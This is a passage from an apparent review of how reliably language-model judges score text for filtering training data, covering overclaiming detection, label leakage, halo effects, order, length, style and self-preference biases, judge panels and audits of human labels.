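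- *invariance*, *S* = *P*[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], over edits that preserve the correct verdict
- *construct sensitivity*, *R* = *P*[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], over edits that change the correct verdict.

A good judge has values of *S* and *R* close to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of the two values is possible, so a high value of one doesn't guarantee a high value of the other. Because *S* and *R* come from separate sets of edits, they can construct, for any two shares *s* and *r*, a judge that keeps its verdict on a share *s* of the harmless edits and changes it on a share *r* of the harmful ones.

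A judge that approves every text has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Neither judge's verdicts depend on the criterion. Most tests of judge bias, such as those for length and formatting, check only that a verdict stays the same when it should, so a judge that approves every text would pass them all.

Chen and colleagues also argue that no single number can replace *S* and *R*, because their average is 0.5 for both of these useless judges and a pass mark of 0.5 or less would let them through. Their argument is weaker than they suggest, since a pass mark above 0.5 would exclude both, along with any judge that reverses its verdicts at random.

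A better reason to report both numbers is that judges with the same average can make different errors, as with true and false positive rates. A judge with *S* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.40 has the same average as one with *S* = 0.80 and *R* = 0.55, but it reacts to a quarter as many harmless differences, so it is probably the better filter when few documents are noisy.

A judge can score high on both *S* and *R* and still be wrong, because these measures compare its verdicts with each other and not with the truth. A judge that called every sound claim an overclaim and every overclaim sound would score 1 on both.

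### Seven judges on overclaiming

The experiment used one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One model edited well-supported claims, a model from a second family checked that the facts had not changed, and models from other families served as judges. Three people, who didn't know which version was the original, decided whether either version claimed more than the evidence allowed. They labelled 478 pairs and agreed with each other 85% of the time. The final test kept 246 harmful edits and 96 harmless ones.

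It was important to leave that decision to people. In an earlier version of the test, a model had to confirm that each edit strengthened the claim. It rejected all 12 of the checked edits that made a claim more certain, each time identifying the change but judging it unimportant. A test built that way would have kept only the defects that a model can already detect. Any planted-defect test that relies on a model to approve its items runs this risk.

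Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts. Changing the cutoff raises either *S* or *R* and lowers the other, so they compared judges at cutoffs where *S* was at least 0.90. The last two columns break *R* down into edits that widen a claim's scope and edits that strengthen its commitment.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R*, scope | *R*, strength |
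|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

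On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of harmful edits, which should have changed it. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, missed 44% of the harmful edits.

A judge that missed an edit here may still have lowered its grade, but not enough to cross the cutoff. In the paired tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, judges compared both versions and picked out overclaims at least 94% of the time. The lower figures are more relevant to a filter that scores documents one at a time against a threshold.

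The judges are also less closely matched than "matched invariance" implies. GLM-4.7 Flash used its scale so coarsely that it had only two usable cutoffs, and a finer scale might have allowed a higher *R* at an *S* closer to 0.90. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. But random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity, because its verdict changed after only 8% of harmless edits.

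The values of *S* may be too favorable. The researchers had planned two kinds of harmless edit that lengthen a sentence, but dropped both because the annotators disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim. In some cases the words clearly did, because the model that wrote the edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The remaining harmless edits changed only formatting, formality or the order of clauses.

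Most of these judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Nobody has yet repeated the test with another criterion. A judge that misses overclaims could still detect harmful content or arithmetic errors, which may be easier to see in a single text.

### Wider claims and firmer claims

A *scope* edit makes a claim cover more cases, as when "clay soils" becomes "all soils". A *strength* edit makes the claim more certain without changing which cases it covers, as when "may raise" becomes "raises". The judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the gap was only 0.3 points.

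| Edit | Group | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removed condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removed hedge | Strength | 21.0% |

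Chen and colleagues predicted the gap before running the test. They reasoned that a sentence still reads fluently after someone deletes a hedge or a condition, and that nothing in it shows what is missing. The results for individual edits don't fit this explanation well. Judges noticed removed conditions more often than two of the four scope edits, and they noticed added intensifiers, which are visible in the text, almost as rarely as removed hedges.

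Dividing the edits into scope and strength accounts for 40% of the variation between the seven types of edit. A grouping the researchers tried later, based on whether an edit changes an explicit statement of scope or a word of degree or certainty, accounts for 50%. The gap between scope and strength edits is probably real for these judges, but it is less clear that those are the right names for the two groups.

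The abstract also reports that pressure to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the body of the paper lists that experiment as not yet run. Such opposite effects would explain why models told to be accurate sometimes overgeneralise more.

At these rates, a filter for overclaiming would keep nearly four in five sentences that had lost a necessary hedge. The filtered training data would still contain many tentative findings stated as facts.

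### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers often take agreement with a public set of labels as evidence that a judge follows its criterion. Chen and colleagues tested how closely a program can match such labels without understanding the text. They trained simple classifiers on length, on counts of things such as digits and punctuation, and on short strings of characters. Each classifier had to predict which of two responses was labeled as preferred.

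| Label set | Source of the labels | Accuracy from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7% |

The paper reports a range of 55% to 67% for five sets, but that range covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses rather than comparisons, and the classifiers predicted those ratings barely better than chance.

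These figures raise the baseline for a judge. If a judge agrees with 80% of a set's labels and a surface classifier agrees with 67%, the judge's advantage is 13 points, rather than the 30 it would have over a 50% baseline. The figures don't show that judges rely on the same features as the classifiers. Some of those features may also be valid signs of quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. Strings of three to five characters include many short words, so the classifier that uses them has some information about content.

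Such clues are hard to remove. RewardBench was designed to keep preferred responses no longer than rejected ones, so that length would not reveal the answer. But in the released set, choosing the shorter response is correct 59.7% of the time, so length is still a clue. RM-Bench presents each pair in three deliberately chosen styles, which probably explains why its labels are the hardest to predict.

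Planted-defect tests can leak the label much more badly, because the process that creates the defect also shapes the text. In one synthetic set from an overlapping group of researchers, surface features identified the preferred response in 99.6% of pairs. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that its fixed rotation of prompt templates happened to match the alternation of correct and incorrect answers, so the template alone revealed the label. The set had passed every check in place at the time.

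A developer can check the test pairs for surface cues by training a classifier on surface features alone, keeping all edits of the same source document in the same split. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines three public benchmarks for cues that could inflate a judge's score and recommends reporting such tests alongside the main result.

### Halo in models and people

When a judge scores several criteria, its overall impression may influence each score. Psychologists have studied this *halo* effect in human raters since 1920. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by changing one quality at a time, which isn't possible with existing essays.

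In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. *Residual halo* is the average correlation, between different criteria, of the differences between actual and predicted scores. It is high if a judge that scores an essay unexpectedly well on one criterion tends to do the same on the others.

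Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian essays on five criteria. Their mean residual halo was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Trained human raters of two sets of English essays ranged from 0 to 0.26, so the average model showed about as much halo as the human raters who showed the most.

This comparison, which Sunkavalli registered before collecting data, mixes two languages and two sets of criteria. Sunkavalli later had judges score the English essays on the criteria the human raters had used.

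| Essays | Judges | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. The human raters are the same as in the original comparison, but their figures are much higher because the calculation now includes the judges. Because the result depends so much on the method, Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or people show more halo, and treats the original comparison with 0.264 as superseded.

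The study is evidence against the claim that only models show a halo effect. The effect is still a problem for a developer who wants to select documents by separate scores for accuracy, style and educational value. If a single impression drives all three scores, they give the filter less information than they appear to, whether the rater is a model or a person.

### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

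One remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't adjust one score to match another. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Part of the drop may be statistical, because separate calls have separate random errors, which lower the correlation between scores even if the judge distinguishes the criteria no better. The test measured only halo, not whether the scores became more accurate.

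Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured agreement with human labels instead. They cite Hu and colleagues and Feuer and colleagues' *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), among others, as reasons to judge criteria separately, but they also tested judging them together. Three inexpensive judges from 2026 assessed 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one call, which gave about 5,000 verdicts per judge for each method.

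The first two columns of figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a judge read the whole rubric. The last two come from a sample of 106 texts that the researchers ran again.

| Judge | All texts | Without learner essays | Verdicts changed by switching method | Verdicts changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11% | 7% |
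| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22% | 12% |

Switching between a separate call for each criterion and one call with the whole rubric changed more verdicts than repeating the same request did, but separate calls did not make the judges more accurate overall. The clearest differences favoured the whole rubric. With it, Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points on essays by learners of English, because they marked less harshly essays that they had scored too low in separate calls. This suggests that they used the scale better rather than understood each criterion better, and Luna became less accurate on cohesion, one of the six criteria. Separate calls did better by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on HelpSteer2, although the evidence for both is weaker.

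A judge can show less halo with no change in accuracy, partly because the human labels may contain halo too. In the HelpSteer2 labels, correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, so a judge that separated the two properly might agree with those labels less often. Planted defects would be a better test, since a researcher can damage an answer's correctness and leave the rest alone, but neither study compared the two methods that way.

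Using a separate call for each criterion took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the smaller increase in cost mainly to the judges' written output, which they produce for every criterion under either method. Most of the texts were short, and the cost of rereading each document would matter more with long web pages.

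Using a separate call for each criterion also can't remove the kind of confusion Hu and colleagues found. Their judges were already given one criterion per call, and GPT-3.5-turbo still took 2.78 points off a text's grammar score for factual errors. Developers can test their own filters for this by planting faults that the criterion should ignore, such as spelling mistakes in accurate pages, alongside faults it should catch.

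## Effects of order, length, style and choice of judge model

Besides the faults in a text, a judge's verdict can depend on factors such as which of two texts comes first, how long each one is and which model wrote it. Researchers have studied these biases since 2023, mostly on chatbot answers. Some early estimates of their size have fallen as models improved or researchers measured them more carefully, but the preference for certain styles is large.

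### Order

A judge that compares two texts may favour one because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They showed each pair of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark in both orders, then measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

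Order matters more when the texts are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, swapping the order changed 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 14% of GPT-5-Chat's. When one model had written all six, it changed 25% and 44%. Human verdicts differed between the two orders 15% of the time for the first set of answers and 33% for the second, but different people judged each order, so those figures include ordinary disagreement.

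Some verdicts reverse by chance when the two texts swap places. If a judge picks text A with probability *p* whatever the order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed across four families of open models from 2024, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Rates above 50% mean the judges were responding to the order.

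A popular test for position bias, showing the judge two identical texts, can miss it. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B rated all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts as ties. But in 58 of 60 pairs that differed in wording and met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports a bias of at most 0.04 for five judges and calls it negligible, but that test also used identical pairs.

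In a data filter, order bias affects only pairwise comparisons. If a judge chooses by position alone in 20% of pairs and gets 95% of the others right, its accuracy is 86% when the order is random. A fixed order is more dangerous. The standard loading program for RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, puts every chosen response first. With that order, a judge that favours the first position would confirm the existing labels, including the swapped ones it was supposed to find.

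The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This removes the bias but doubles the number of judge calls, and it doesn't show which text is better when the verdicts differ. On MT-Bench, Soumik found that this method raised agreement with human labels by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.7 to 3 points for the other four judges. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and a tie counts as an error, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11 points.

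### Length

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. A correlation of 0.01 corresponds to 0.01% of the variance in verdicts. They contrast this result with studies from around 2023, which attributed 20–40% of the variance to length and style.

Soumik tested five of the same models and got a very different result. A model expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, and judges compared each expansion with the original. The last two columns of the table show the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version, so 0 means no preference.

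| Judge | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Preference for padded answers, Soumik | Preference for markdown, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The padded pairs are the better test because only they separate length from content. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer is often more complete, so even a fair judge would normally show some correlation with length. All 21 values are oddly close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. The result may partly reflect how the researchers calculated it. They caution that they used a single prompt and don't claim to have shown that length bias is gone.

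A weakness of Soumik's test is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may have led Gemini judges to favor it, but that wouldn't explain Llama's score. All five judges also preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so missing content does affect their choices. Length bias now seems to be specific to particular judges.

A filter whose judge favours longer text keeps padded documents and removes concise ones. None of the prompting strategies that Soumik tried reduced this bias in every model. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts and gave no reward to any response more than 300 words longer than its rival. Such a cap is easy to apply but also penalises long answers that are better than their rivals. Choosing another judge may be the simplest remedy. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found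 length bias in three of the four judges it compared, but not in Skywork, and recommends deciding which biases are acceptable before choosing a judge.

### Formatting and Wikipedia style

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) to the same content in plain prose. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the bias only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

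Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how style affects a real pretraining filter. They had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random documents from FineWeb, the corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three student classifiers scored both versions for educational value. One was the FineWeb-Edu student, and the other two were Nvidia classifiers trained on the ratings of different judges.

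| Student classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Documents that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The body of the paper reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would reverse its decision on 6% of documents, or roughly 6,000. The abstract gives about 7%, but that is probably the figure for the Mixtral classifier, which the body lists as over 7%. Even 6% is a lot for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of its input tokens. At a stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of documents newly passed.

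Rewriting a short review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it as a Wikipedia-style article, with the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", raised its score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and is enough to pass. The score of a post inviting readers to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while that of a worksheet on binary code, already at 4.17, stayed almost the same. In a separate test on 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

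Some of the increase is justified, because the FineWeb-Edu prompt rewards coherent, well-organised writing, and rewriting a messy page can make it better teaching material. The rewriting model also sometimes broke its instructions, for example by ending the binary worksheet with a new sentence recommending it to educators. But a change of style doesn't make a tea review suitable for a classroom, so raising its score for style alone is a mistake.

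These results show a fault in the student classifiers. No judge scored both versions, so the experiment can't show whether the students learned the bias from their judges. The bias could also come from the embedding model that all three students use, which reads at most 512 tokens.

To examine the judge, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer model than the original judge. The researchers conclude that much of the classifiers' trouble comes from the judge. The gap suggests that the judge is too generous, but it doesn't show that style affects the judge's scores.

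The 100 documents were also far from typical. The researchers began with those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then chose equal numbers at each level of the judge's score. Most web pages score low, so this greatly over-represents pages with high scores, including mistakenly high ones. The average gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller than 0.77.

Developers risk selecting text for its style rather than its content. A website owner who wanted to get text into a training corpus could have a model rewrite it as an encyclopedia article. Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging, which is easy and would prevent headings and bullet points from influencing the judge, but would not remove an encyclopedic tone.

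### A preference for the model's own text

Judges tend to rate text from their own or related models more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers in this way, with or without a rubric. Revealing the names slightly weakened the effect.

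A likely reason judges favour responses from their own model family is that they find the text more familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned each token about twice the probability, on average, when the response came from their own family rather than another. Adjusting for this difference removed 61% of the family preference, though they describe this as an association rather than proof of a cause. Prompted judges may therefore share a weakness with the old perplexity filters, which also favoured predictable text.

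This bias is easily confused with a difference in quality. In the same study, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other judges, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Without that comparison, the Qwen judge looks biased and the Yi judge looks neutral, because Qwen wrote better answers. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

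Many earlier estimates of self-preference didn't account for how judges behave on questions they can't answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four earlier studies, mostly with models from 2024. Where a judge had given a wrong answer, they replaced it with another model's wrong answer and found that the judge often favoured that one as well. On average, this behaviour accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that an apparent preference among ten judges disappeared once it controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

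The result from Ansari and colleagues is harder to dismiss because the study compares different judges on the same answer and covers current models, but it had no answer key. A model that has learned something false about a drug will repeat it in its answer and then judge it correct, which would raise its ranking of that answer even if it were not favoring its own style.

Under either explanation, a judge used to filter synthetic data may accept errors it would have made itself if it comes from the same family as the generator. Hiding the generator's name doesn't help, so the practical remedy is to use a judge from another family. The problem matters much less for ordinary web pages written by people.

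### Wording and scale

Usami and colleagues gave two judges 102 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, each with one answer marked as better, and used either a neutral or a stricter version of the criterion. With the stricter wording, Qwen2.5-32B's share of correct choices fell from 82% to 59%, and Qwen3.6-35B's from 87% to 79%. In an earlier test with the Qwen2.5 model, the correct choices lost under strict wording had become ties. The stricter prompt seems to increase the evidence the judge needs to pick a winner. Even a small change in wording may therefore change how many documents a filter removes, so developers should reset the threshold after every prompt edit.

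A judge may also apply different standards from one comparison to the next. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, their verdicts reversed 16% less often when the order of the answers was swapped. Most data filters already use a fixed rubric, which gives them part of this benefit if the rubric is specific enough to leave little room for interpretation.

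More elaborate prompts don't help every judge. Soumik had judges use a rubric, reason step by step and compare each pair of responses in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels from 58% to 69.5% on MT-Bench, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 66.5% to 53.5% on LLMBar.

A judge's verdict can also depend on whether it scores answers one at a time or compares them directly. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from the two methods matched in 69% of the easier pairs but only 33% of the harder ones. Tied scores probably explain much of the disagreement, as they did for GPT-5 in Landesberg's data.

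### Repeated runs

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its verdict on the same text can change from run to run. Setting the *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it, perhaps because of small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison three to five times with 17 judges at temperature zero. Single runs matched a judge's majority verdict 94–99.5% of the time on MT-Bench and 92–99% on the harder JudgeBench.

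Choices between two texts are more stable than grades on a fine scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own majority choice 96% of the time in this audit, but it repeated its grades less than half the time in the overclaiming test by Chen and colleagues. In a filter, this variation mostly affects documents near the threshold, so a rerun would keep a somewhat different set of those documents.

Repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first text would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also had the strongest order bias.

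Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority vote helps only if its mistakes are random. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled each judge several times at a higher temperature. The correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 1 means a judge always repeats its mistakes. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

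### Replacing the judge

Developers switch models because providers retire old ones and because they want to use better ones. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of upgrade on four datasets. They moved to larger models using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and to newer releases using four versions of MiniMax's M2.

Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, with a smaller but reliable gain on human votes from Chatbot Arena. No other single upgrade gave a statistically reliable gain, and consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points. On PandaLM, another set of human preferences, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Bias fell as accuracy rose. Swapping the order of the two answers on LLMBar reversed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 15% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, the newest MiniMax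 release.

Two judges with similar accuracy could keep different documents. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 30%. The best judge also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench in the audit by Norman and colleagues, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness.

If a developer changes judges halfway through a corpus, the two halves may be judged with different standards and biases. This can happen even if the model name stays the same, since providers sometimes update a hosted model without notice. An open model won't change if the developer stores its files. With a hosted model, the developer can rerun the judge on a fixed set of clean and noisy examples at intervals and reset the threshold if the error rates change.

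### Panels of judges

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so using a panel of them reduces these problems less than it would if their errors were independent. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the true label. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

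*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

A panel of nine judge models, voting on each item, was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them with other established methods, closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and nine judges with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of those 51 may not be real errors, because the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

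Panels can still be useful when a developer has no labelled examples to show which judge is best, since the average member of Kohli's panel was right only 67.5% of the time. Verga and colleagues, who popularised panels in 2024, reached a more favourable conclusion because, as Kohli notes, they compared panels with the average judge. Mixing model families can also offset each model's preference for its own text. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's make-up altered 18.5% of its verdicts.

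Having judges debate is riskier. Feng and colleagues found that panels made verdicts slightly more consistent, but debate between copies of Qwen3-4B raised its rate of order reversals from 13% to 33% on the easier answers. Yang and colleagues saw gains of 24 to 32 points when a weak judge debated a strong one, but their program recorded any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for the first text and kept no count of these, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

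Using nine judges in a data filter costs about nine times as much as using one, but provides little more information than two independent votes. The money is better spent on a check that makes different errors from the judges, such as the rule-based program in the clinical test described earlier.

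## Checks against human labels on real datasets

Researchers choose which defects to plant, but natural defects may be subtler, rarer or of a kind nobody thought of. Testing a judge on those requires people to label real examples by hand. This is slow, and people make mistakes too, but it avoids the assumptions about neighbouring examples needed to estimate a judge's errors without labels.

### Finding wrong labels through disagreement

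One way to look for mistakes in a dataset's human labels is to have a language model label the examples again. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using four datasets that pair a source text with a sentence and record whether the two are consistent. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent".

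GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, labelled 160 examples from each dataset, using four differently worded prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities the models gave to each answer. They took the more probable answer as the models' label and its probability as their confidence, which was 98% in the Clinton example.

Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed examples in random order, without seeing either label. They agreed on 76% of them at first and 93% after discussion. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

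| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements where the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39% | 17% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34% | 21% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 18% | 8% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 23% | 6% | 28% |

Across the four datasets, the researchers sided with the models in about 46% of disagreements. If the models had labelled by coin toss, only about 13% of the disputed labels would have been wrong, which is the datasets' average error rate. The models can therefore find errors, but more than half of the labels they disputed were correct. The share of disputed labels that were wrong rose with the models' confidence, to more than two thirds above 95% confidence. Deleting or changing every disputed example would therefore do much more harm than acting only on the most confident disagreements.

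If the experts' verdicts are right, the error rates of 6% to 21% are minimums for these samples, because nobody rechecked examples where the models agreed with the original label. Allowing for sampling error, Nahum and colleagues put the lower bounds for the full datasets at 3% to 16%.

They also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on other examples from the same datasets. Removing the examples with confident disagreements, or reversing their labels, improved its performance by up to 4%. Doing the same to random examples did not produce this gain. At the highest confidence, reversing labels worked better than removing examples, probably because it kept more data.

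The gain may be somewhat inflated. A test label could change only where it differed from the models' label, so every correction moved the test set towards the models' answers. Reversing training labels also moved DeBERTa towards those answers. The same problem affects GPT-4's own AUC on these datasets, which rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after the corrections.

### Newer audits

Later audits have found even higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers with training in logic read 275 examples from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found translation errors in about 42% of the examples from each. FOLIO's rate is high partly because 73 of its examples are stories of about six sentences, and an error in any sentence makes the whole example count as wrong.

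Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations. That false positive rate is low for a dataset with so many errors, but if only 1% of the examples were wrong, it would limit precision to about 25%.

The judge answers "yes", "no" or "?" (for an ambiguous sentence or an uncertain verdict), and rewrites any translation it doesn't accept. A reviewer then reads the "?" examples first and the "no" examples next. In a simulation with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had read 20% of the examples, compared with 76% when the examples were read in random order. Correcting 20% of the examples could raise FOLIO from 57.5% to 77.5% at most, so the judge's rewrites must have added at least 12.5 points. But on 213 translations known to be correct, rewriting lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

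*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audits MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce the original labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculated each score five times without seeing the original label, and the researchers accepted a new label only if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

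Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves, most of them without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 74% of cases and the original in 20%. These figures show that the model was usually right when the two labels were far apart, but they don't apply to the whole benchmark because the researchers chose only such cases. Only one physician reviewed each case. A model trained on the new labels scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' cases than one trained on the originals.

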